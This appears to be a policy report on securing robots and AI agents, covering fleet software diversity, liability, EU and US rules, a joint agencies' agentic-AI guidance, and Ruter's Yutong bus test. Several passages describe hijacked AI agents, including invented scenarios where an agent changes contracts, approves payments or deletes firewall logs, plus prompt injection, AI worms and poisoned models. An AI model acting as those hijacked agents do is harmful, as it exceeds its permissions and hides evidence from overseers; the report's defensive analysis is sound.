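A fleet that runs several kinds of software is less likely to fail all at once. Suppose a company has 10,000 robots, and each kind of software has a 10% chance per year of suffering an attack that takes over every robot running it.

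| | One kind of software | Four kinds, 2,500 robots each |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of robots hijacked per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that at least one attack succeeds | 10% | 34% |
| Chance of losing all 10,000 | 10% | 0.01% |

Mixing replaces a small chance of catastrophe with more frequent, smaller attacks, but does not lower the average loss. This is worthwhile if the company can cope with losing 2,500 robots but not 10,000. Mixing can also stop an ordinary worm, because an infected robot meets fewer robots it can infect.

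This defence requires the company to write, test and install repairs for four systems instead of one. If its engineers fall behind, the chance of a successful attack on each kind of system could rise well above 10%, and the average loss would rise too. A small maker may be safer with one system that it maintains well.

The figure of 0.01% also assumes that the four kinds fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption with 27 versions of a program that students had written separately from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because different programmers made similar mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a stronger approach, in which the backup uses a different method or type of sensor, so it shares fewer weaknesses with the main system.

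AI further reduces the benefit of using different systems. The adaptive worm that Guan and colleagues built could attack several kinds of computer, and a reworded AgentWorm spread on Hermes as well as OpenClaw. Robots that run different software may still share a vulnerable cloud service. A company that can afford to make only a few parts different should probably start with its backups and stop switch, because it will need them when its other systems have failed.

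## Who has to secure these systems, and what do the rules require?

Only a robot's maker can build in signed updates, a separate safety controller or a reliable stop switch. Whether it does so depends on what customers will pay for, what the maker would owe after an attack and what the law requires.

### Why makers may spend too little on security

A shopper can compare the suction and battery life of two robot vacuums but can't see that one of them accepts commands from strangers. Buyers won't pay extra for security they can't see, so a maker that spends money on it may lose sales to a cheaper rival that doesn't. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 with the example of used cars, whose buyers can't tell the good ones from the bad.

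Some of the harm also falls on strangers, as when cameras infected with the Mirai malware knocked websites offline. Even a well-informed buyer has little reason to pay to protect strangers.

Suppose better security would cost a robot maker $2 million a year and lower the yearly chance of a fleet-wide hijacking from 5% to 1%. A hijacking would do $100 million of harm, including $20 million to the maker from repairs and lost sales. The spending would prevent an average of $4 million of harm a year, twice its cost. But it would save the maker only $800,000 a year, so a maker that considered only its own costs would not spend the money.

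Liability law can correct this by requiring the maker to pay for the rest of the harm, as long as the maker can afford to. A company worth $30 million can't lose more than that, and better security saves it at most $1.2 million a year on average. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers were better than shoppers at recognising a secure robot.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Poor cybersecurity can count as a defect, and the maker remains liable even if a hacker exploited it. A pedestrian hit by a hijacked delivery robot could therefore claim against the maker. A company whose hijacked AI agent deleted its business files could not use the directive and would have to rely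 on its contract or other national law.

### What the law requires

Five sets of rules cover much of the ground, though several do not fully apply yet.

| Rule | What it covers | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Cars, vans, lorries and buses | An approved system for managing cyber risks | In the EU, new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024 |
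| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most connected devices and software on sale | Secure design, repairs and updates | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines, including many robots | Protection against tampering that could make the machine dangerous | 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Resistance to attempts to alter their behaviour | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
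| US connected vehicle rule | Cars and light trucks | No key software or hardware linked to China or Russia | Software from model year 2027, hardware from model year 2030 |

UN Regulation 155 requires type approval, meaning that an authority must approve a vehicle design before the maker can sell it. The authority first checks how the company finds and manages cyber risks, then how it applied this process to the vehicle. The company must keep watching for attacks after the sale and report at least once a year. In the United States, carmakers instead certify their own vehicles, and federal guidance on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary, although the government can order a recall for a safety defect.

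The Cyber Resilience Act is the broadest of the five. It requires makers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect them from unauthorised access and supply security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. It also covers a maker's cloud service if one of the product's functions depends on it, which matters because the worst flaws in robot vacuums were in the cloud. Makers must have a policy for handling reports from outside researchers, so Hypershell's reply that it was not pursuing such reports would be hard to defend in Europe after December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but makers of most products can assess their own compliance.

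Since September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in their product. A flaw like Shark's, which a researcher found and no criminal is known to have used, would not trigger this duty.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine's control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and connecting another device must not make the machine dangerous. The machine must also keep evidence of any changes to the software its safety depends on, which would help investigators tell an attack from a fault.

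Article 15 of the AI Act covers attacks on the model itself, including poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained models and inputs designed to mislead. It was due to apply to listed high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products a year later, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed both dates.

The US Commerce Department's vehicle rule, issued in January 2025, targets the systems that connect a car to the outside world and the software that drives it without a human. It also bars carmakers under Chinese or Russian control from selling new cars with such systems in the United States, even if they build the cars there. The rule does not cover vehicles over 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), such as city buses and heavy lorries.

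### What falls between them

A humanoid robot sold in Europe will have to meet both the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act, but neither was written specifically for a machine that can do almost any physical job. Makers assess risks from a product's intended use and foreseeable misuse, which works for a lawnmower but much less well for a general-purpose robot. In the United States, the vehicle rule does not apply to a humanoid, even one with the same cameras, radio and foreign maker as a car the rule would ban.

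Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers a software agent depends on how the supplier delivers it. The Act covers a browser with a built-in agent because people install it, but it generally doesn't cover an agent that runs entirely on the supplier's servers and comes with no product. Free software such as OpenClaw may also fall outside the Act if nobody supplies it commercially. Under the AI Act, an assistant that reads office email isn't usually a high-risk system, even if it holds many passwords.

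If susceptibility to prompt injection, an attack that uses malicious text, counts as a known exploitable vulnerability, it is unclear how anyone could legally sell an agent that reads email, since no maker can yet rule out such attacks. Regulators will probably have to judge whether the controls around an agent limit the harm enough.

Products made only for military use fall outside both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act, so armed forces have to set their own requirements when they buy robots.

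### What six security agencies advise

On 30 April 2026, NSA (2026) announced joint guidance for organisations that use AI agents. Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC, produced the guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with CISA and the NSA in the United States and their counterparts in Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Its main advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, never give them broad or unrestricted access, and consider whether a simpler solution, or dropping the task altogether, would be safer.

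In one of its invented examples, an agent handles a company's purchasing and has wide access to the company's email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent made the changes. In another, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because it has permission to write anywhere on the disk.

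The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, with temporary credentials for its most powerful actions. An agent should not be able to change its own permissions. A person should approve actions that could cause harm or are hard to reverse, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. The agencies also advise organisations to start small, give agents more freedom gradually and put reversibility ahead of efficiency.

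This is sound advice, and it addresses the hijackings that researchers have already demonstrated. But it is voluntary, and companies are already ignoring its main point. According to the guidance, agents increasingly work in critical infrastructure and defence, which are not low-risk settings. ASD's ACSC and its partners also suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. If those agents all run on the same model, a deceptive message that works on one may also work on the others, so their approvals are not independent.

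### Ruter's test of a Chinese bus

These rules mostly assume that the maker is trying to keep attackers out. Some governments also worry about the maker itself, because a company that can update a vehicle remotely may be able to disable it.

In August 2025 Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and the surrounding region, tested two electric buses inside a mountain to isolate them from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the VDL could not receive software updates wirelessly. Yutong could access each of its buses directly to update and diagnose them. This access used a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card and extended to the control system for the battery and power supply.

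Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop a bus or disable it, but did not say that Yutong could steer one. Yutong could not watch passengers through the cameras because they had no internet connection. The test revealed a risky capability in a product on sale, but Ruter reported no real shutdown, and there was no evidence that anyone had misused the capability or meant to. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research school, writes that Ruter found the buses to be a national security risk, which is a stronger claim than Ruter made.

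Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said the bus's communications unit had no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes. It also said updates needed the operator's approval and affected only comfort, display and diagnostic functions.

The two accounts conflict more over power than over steering and braking. Cutting off a bus's battery will stop it even if its brakes are perfectly isolated, and Yutong did not directly address that in its reported answer. Ruter tested a bus, so its account of the connection is more convincing than a general denial, but its public statement lacks the technical detail outsiders would need to check it.

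The remedy was fairly simple because the bus had only one connection between its critical systems and the outside world. Ruter could isolate the bus and delay incoming updates to inspect them. It also began developing firewalls and promised stricter requirements for future purchases. Its experts warned that later buses, with more driver assistance and more closely connected systems, would be harder to secure.

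### Does a supplier's country matter?

Matsuoka argues that each product should be judged on its own history and behaviour. He rejects national origin as evidence of a backdoor or as a category of technical risk. A developer in any country can plant a backdoor, and so can someone who later modifies the model, maintains an add-on or breaks into the service that distributes it. The flaws in the Jeep and the Shark vacuums support part of this argument, since both products came from companies with headquarters or major operations in the United States.

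Testing a product's behaviour can't rule out a hidden trigger, and a bus that passes inspection today may run different software after its next update. Buyers therefore also have to consider which company controls the updates and who could force it to misuse them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work. The law is a reason to limit a supplier's access before a crisis, but it doesn't show that any Chinese product contains a backdoor.

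In *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026), a consultation paper on buying buses, Norway's transport ministry accepts parts of both arguments. It says the weaknesses can affect any modern bus and that Chinese actors are unlikely to launch a direct cyberattack on Chinese vehicle brands. But Norway's security authority thinks the opportunity for harm is greater when nearly the whole supply chain is in a country that has no security cooperation with Norway.

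The ministry also worries about concentration. Without new measures, such countries would supply about 60% of Norway's buses by 2033, according to the road authority. An attack on one large supplier could then disable much of the fleet, even if the supplier played no willing part in it. Norway would need those buses to evacuate civilians or move troops in a crisis. Its climate rules have contributed to the problem because they require zero-emission city buses, a market where Chinese makers are strong. The ministry proposes purchasing guidance and a possible security exemption from the climate rules, but no ban.

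The Danish transport company Movia commissioned a review from the consultancy EY, which found no documented reason to single out Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026) notes that EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test the buses. The review is therefore weak evidence about what a maker could do with its access to the buses. Movia had earlier estimated that choosing European-made electric buses over Chinese ones in future contracts would cost an extra 13 to 26 million kroner a year. It now wants clearer contract terms on remote access, updates and the reporting of security incidents.

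Controlling remote access seems a better first step than banning a country's products. Ruter's firewall would help against Yutong itself, a government pressuring Yutong, or a criminal who broke into its servers. Such a break-in is realistic, since experts found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform that Yutong used, though the provider has since fixed them. Limiting any one supplier's share of a fleet addresses a different danger, that many vehicles fail at once, and makes sense for domestic suppliers too.

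### RAND's options and what they would cost

Vermeer and colleagues propose reducing the risk from robots by designing them for safety from the start, favouring specialised machines over general ones, requiring set levels of security and banning some combinations of capabilities. They would also make manufacturers and sellers liable, to encourage good design.

Specialisation means that a robot should have only the sensors, strength, movement and computing power its job requires, and a maker that wants to add more should have to justify it. A hijacker can't make a robot without hands pick up a knife. The restrictions would also depend on where the robot is used. A robot vacuum would need few rules in an ordinary home and more on a military base, and RAND would keep it out of the Oval Office.

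Proposals include banning weapons on civilian robots and banning fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, unless the benefits justify the extreme risk. Robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing power to run artificial general intelligence might need careful regulation, or a ban in sensitive places.

Some of RAND's example rules work against each other. One would allow software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station, which would block an over-the-air attack but could delay an urgent repair. Others would restrict wireless reception while requiring receivers for human control, emergency shutdown and signals that keep robots away from dangerous sites. An attacker could forge a keep-away signal to stop or divert a robot. Limiting onboard computing could also make robots more dependent on vulnerable cloud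 services. Vermeer and colleagues present these rules as examples that would need careful work.

They also acknowledge that bans are hard to enforce. Governments and companies would have to agree that a ban was necessary, malicious makers could ignore it, and legitimate makers could design products that met its wording but defeated its purpose. With millions of robots in use, inspectors could not check them all.

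The hardest objection to restrictions is their economic cost, because the mobility and dexterity that make a hijacked robot dangerous also make it useful to its owner. Vermeer and colleagues concede that few, if any, comprehensive restrictions would avoid risking economic competitiveness, and they expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. They do not estimate what their proposals would cost.

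They still want governments to start now, with dedicated institutions like those that oversee aviation, because designs and standards are easier to change before millions of robots depend on them.
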